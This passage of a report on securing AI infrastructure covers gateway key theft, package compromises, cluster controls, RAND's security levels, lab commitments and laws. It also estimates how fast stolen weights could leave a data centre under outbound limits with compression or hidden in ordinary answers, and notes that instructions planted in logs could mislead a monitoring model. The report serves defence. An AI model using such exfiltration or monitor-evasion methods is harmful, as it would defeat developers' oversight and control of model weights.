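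However, a gateway can enforce its limits only on requests that pass through it. A thief who copies the provider's key can go straight to the provider, so the company's account there needs its own limit. An email alert is a weaker substitute, because cloud billing data can be hours old and the Jet Night attack took less than eight hours. But a hard limit can cut off the company's own application on a busy day, or when an attacker deliberately uses up the budget.

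Microsoft also advises keeping provider keys in a secret manager rather than in environment variables, which the intruder in its LiteLLM case searched first. The gateway still has to fetch the keys, so an intruder who controls it may be able to fetch them too. The secret manager does give the operator a record of each request for a key and a single place to replace one.

### Packages, releases and model files

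More than half of the expected installations avoided the malware in the March LiteLLM compromise, according to PyPI's figures, which are close to a field test of lock files and other ways of pinning package versions. The figures don't show how many of the other installations led to losses.

Waiting periods also keep out malicious releases, but a three-day wait for every update would have left a real server open to an attack like the one on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy. Operators need to install security fixes quickly and ordinary releases slowly, which they can do only if developers label the security fixes. Ollama didn't do this for its Bleeding Llama fix.

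Signed releases guard against packages uploaded from outside a project's build system. They didn't help in October, when LiteLLM's own build system signed a malicious release.

If a new model's publisher offers weights in a format that can't run code, such as safetensors, that format is an easy choice. An operator who needs an older pickle file, or a model with its own code, can open it first in a container with no network connection or credentials.

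### Separated clusters and admission rules

After its break-in, Hugging Face closed the two paths by which datasets could run code, rebuilt the affected machines and introduced stricter admission controls. In Kubernetes, an admission rule checks each request to start or change a container and can refuse it. For example, a rule can reject a container configured with full control of its host or with access to Docker's control socket, which the Kestra intruder used to search other containers.

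Admission rules don't affect what happens inside a container that is already running. An intruder with administrator rights over the cluster may also be able to delete the rules. Operators can limit the damage by running jobs that process files from untrusted users in a separate cluster, with credentials that don't work anywhere else. They then have more systems to maintain, and GPUs sometimes stand idle in one cluster while jobs wait in another. Hugging Face doesn't describe its new rules, so outsiders can't judge whether they would stop a similar attack.

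### Watching processes and bills

A gateway has a narrow job, so unusual behaviour is fairly easy to define. Microsoft has published searches that look for a gateway starting a command line or a download tool, reading the secrets of its container's main process, or preparing the processor for cryptocurrency mining. Each of these can be ordinary maintenance, so Microsoft advises investigators to prioritise cases where several occur together. Microsoft doesn't say how often the searches raise false alarms.

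Investigating the RAGFlow server's first contact with the intruder's address might have prevented the theft. But this kind of monitoring can miss code that runs inside an existing process, and it can't detect someone using a stolen provider key from another computer.

In that situation, the bill may be the first warning. Sysdig recommends that security and finance staff both review sudden rises in model use. These reviews work best when normal use is steady.

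AI can help staff work through the alerts. A language model flagged the attack on Hugging Face, but one success doesn't show how many attacks such a system misses. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage and misbehaviour by staff or models. Attackers may try to mislead a monitoring model by putting instructions in the logs it reads, a weakness that ordinary alarms don't have.

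### Which control would have stopped which attack

Some victims have named the failure that let the attacker in. For the other incidents in the table, we inferred the control from published accounts of how the attack unfolded.

| Incident | Control that would probably have interrupted it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM gateway | No public access to management functions; outbound filter | Inference, in line with Microsoft's advice |
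| RAGFlow | Outbound filter, since the stolen keys went to a bare IP address | Inference |
| Kestra | Private network; no access to Docker's socket | Inference |
| MLflow | Metadata service that requires a token or header | Inference |
| Ray clusters (ShadowRay) | Private network or token login | Inference, in line with Anyscale's advice |
| LiteLLM release, March | Fixed scanner version; separate build steps; no permanent publishing credentials in the build | Victim's finding |
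| LiteLLM release, October | Cancelling the leaked master key | Victim's finding |
| Hugging Face | Refusing to run code from datasets | Victim's finding |
| Uber | Faster cancellation of the provider's credentials | Inference |
| Cursor | Removing passwords and keys from stored agent sessions | Inference from the victim's account |
| Jet Night | Spending limit on the provider account | Inference |

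Outsiders can often see that a server was open to the internet, but they rarely know a company's internal approval rules or which keys it forgot to revoke. Their inferences about which defences would have helped may therefore overstate the value of network controls. Victims know more, but they have a reason to emphasise a cause they have already fixed. In most of these cases, a second control could also have limited the damage.

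### Tests and surveys

Hardware researchers have tested defences most directly, because they can run the same attack with and without a protection. Error correction, for instance, increased the time GPUThor needed to take over a graphics card from about a minute to about four days. Researchers could test gateway defences in a similar way by putting an outbound filter on half of their decoys, but none of the decoy studies described above made such a comparison.

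Before-and-after evidence from companies is hard to interpret. LiteLLM improved its release process after a compromise in March, but was compromised again seven months later through a different weakness. The improvements were not enough to prevent the second compromise, although they may have stopped other attempts that nobody noticed.

Surveys of adoption are weak evidence of effectiveness. Most of the adopters in the confidential-computing survey were only running pilots, and a group that promotes the technology helped conduct the survey. Wiz's scan of 3,074 gateways is more useful because Wiz checked whether strangers could access the gateways instead of asking the owners. But the scan covered only gateways reachable from the internet, which are probably less well protected than those on private networks.

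Anthropic has published a controlled comparison for a different kind of defence, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Its automated attack system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic has not published a similar test of how well it protects its model weights.

### RAND's five security levels

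An ordinary company's precautions wouldn't stop a determined state from stealing a frontier model. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and proposed five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Multi-factor login; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
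| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when in use; eight layers |

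The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The levels are therefore based on informed judgement, and nobody has measured how often an SL3 system stops a criminal group.

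In 2024 RAND judged that Security Level 5 (SL5) could not yet be achieved, and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a US national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into a standard for data centres.

RAND's 2026 design for highly secure facilities uses one-way data links and strictly separated parts. The researchers say operators could build it now with proven technology. But its fixed software and limited connections may suit a government office better than a company that changes its models every few weeks and serves them to the public.

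### What laboratories commit to

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025) describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must approve access to model weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. To set these limits, Anthropic had to find out which data was leaving and why, which also made it better at detecting intruders.

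Anthropic's commitments have since become less strict. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security of roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to reaching that level alone.

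Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. Both points can be right. An unconditional promise could leave the least careful companies in the lead, but outsiders can't plan around a promise the company can withdraw.

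Anthropic now publishes goals and reports its progress towards them. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but the public version leaves out sensitive details. Its *Previous goals* records that in May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation slows work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had done little on the physical security that would go with them.

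Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. This check could help detect an attack like Eclypsium's, in which someone changes a model in memory. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has so far exposed one harmless fault.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also refers to RAND's security levels. Its February 2025 version recommended about SL2 for future models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for future models that could fully automate AI research. A speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, but noted that no company states this publicly.

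### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the weights are large. If a model takes up one terabyte and its data centre lets out no more than 10 megabytes a second, a complete copy takes about 28 hours to send out.

A patient thief would use only a small share of the outbound data allowance, because using all of it would leave no room for customers' answers and somebody would soon notice. The thief could also compress the model weights first.

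| Share of the limit the thief uses | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 28 hours | 1.7 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10% | 12 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1% | 116 days | 7 days | 28 hours |

A thief who compresses a model's weights 100-fold can steal them as quickly with 1% of the traffic as with all of it and no compression. The 100-fold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can use much stronger compression than a company that runs the model, because the thief can repair the damage later with extra training, whereas the company needs the model to work immediately after decompression.

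The evidence for 16-fold compression comes from a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers reduced each weight from 16 bits to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold. After retraining, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell much further at a similar level of compression, from 70.5% to 48.5%, though that model received far less retraining. The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker still. The researchers measured how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, but didn't test whether the model still worked well.

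Companies also often run models with 8 or even 4 bits per weight. If the terabyte in the example is already in 8-bit weights, the thief can compress it only about half as much, and the times in the last two columns double.

Brown and colleagues also calculated how long a thief would need to steal a very large model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers to users. Under their assumptions, stealing the full model from a service that produces only text would take about 16 years, or about six months if the weights were compressed 32-fold. They assume the company has a 0.1% chance of detecting the theft each day, so the six-month theft would succeed about 83% of the time. If the daily chance were 1%, that would fall to about 15%. Slowing a theft is therefore much more useful when monitoring is good.

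Defenders can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3% of their size by having the model rewrite them briefly and compressing the result. If the 10 megabytes a second in the example were all uncompressed text, the data centre could lower its limit to 0.3 megabytes a second. A thief who used the whole allowance would then need 39 days to take the full terabyte. But customers would receive shortened answers, and the method doesn't help with pictures or video.

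In another experiment, a small model received only ten yes-or-no answers from a large one. This corrected 23–72% of the small model's mistakes on easier tests that the stronger models could solve. But the small model often improved almost as much when it answered its own questions, so much of the benefit seems to come from extra reasoning.

Some of RAND's experts thought limits on outbound data were very useful and would hardly affect customers, while others expected them to be ineffective and to seriously harm legitimate use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such limits with identity checks on customers and a rule that every outgoing message must answer an incoming one. A separate system can then check whether the model would plausibly have given those answers, which makes it harder to hide other data in them.

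If someone steals the weights anyway, a watermark may help investigators trace them to their source. Brown and colleagues hid a code in a model's weights that recorded when and where the copy was made. The code took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but they didn't test it against a thief who tried to remove it. Two other defences did less well. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress, and an attacker could undo regular rearrangements of the weights.

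Outbound limits don't protect the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a training technique in a short conversation. It proposes a separate set of five levels for such knowledge.

### Legal duties and official guidance

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights. It doesn't prescribe a RAND security level or any particular control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. In a policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggests counting any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights.

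New York's RAISE Act will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

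These laws apply to few companies. Others have mainly voluntary guidance, such as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the NSA and agencies in four other countries, advises operators to keep model weights in a separate, tightly restricted area. NIST's guidance on AI data centres is still a draft. US federal agencies must meet CISA's deadlines for fixing exploited flaws, and any company can choose to follow them.

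### Objections from operators and researchers

Many researchers worry that strict security slows their work. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity and collaboration, and LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in October to release fixes faster. RAND proposes building restricted tools that let researchers run and study a model without being able to copy it. These should help with routine experiments, but researchers who need to change how the weights are stored or loaded will still have to wait for approval. Anthropic could use its prototypes to measure how much such restrictions slow research, but it has not published a figure.

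Updates also carry risks for operators. A new version of a serving engine can change a model's speed or break a feature, and restarting a large model interrupts service. An operator with spare machines can run the new version beside the old one and move users over gradually. Others can sometimes switch off the vulnerable feature until they have tested the update. Because attackers exploit few of the recorded flaws, it makes sense to start with servers that outsiders can reach and flaws known to have been exploited. However, an operator who waited for an entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws would not have acted in time to prevent the LMDeploy attack.

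The lack of independent checks is harder to answer. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has "broadly achieved" its goals, and the public sees an edited list. Some secrecy is justified because a full description of the defences would help attackers. Independent reviewers can see confidential details without publishing them, and Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports. Mandatory audits would be stronger, since a company couldn't skip them, but Illinois won't require them until 2028.

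Small operators often have no security staff. They can pay a hosting company to run their models, but this also means trusting the host with their keys and data, as Fireworks' customers discovered. Those who run their own server don't need most of RAND's measures, because a state is unlikely to steal weights that anyone can download. Their first tasks are to keep the server off the public internet, replace default keys and set a spending limit with each model provider. For an Ollama server used by one person, leaving the default network setting unchanged can be enough to keep it off the public internet.
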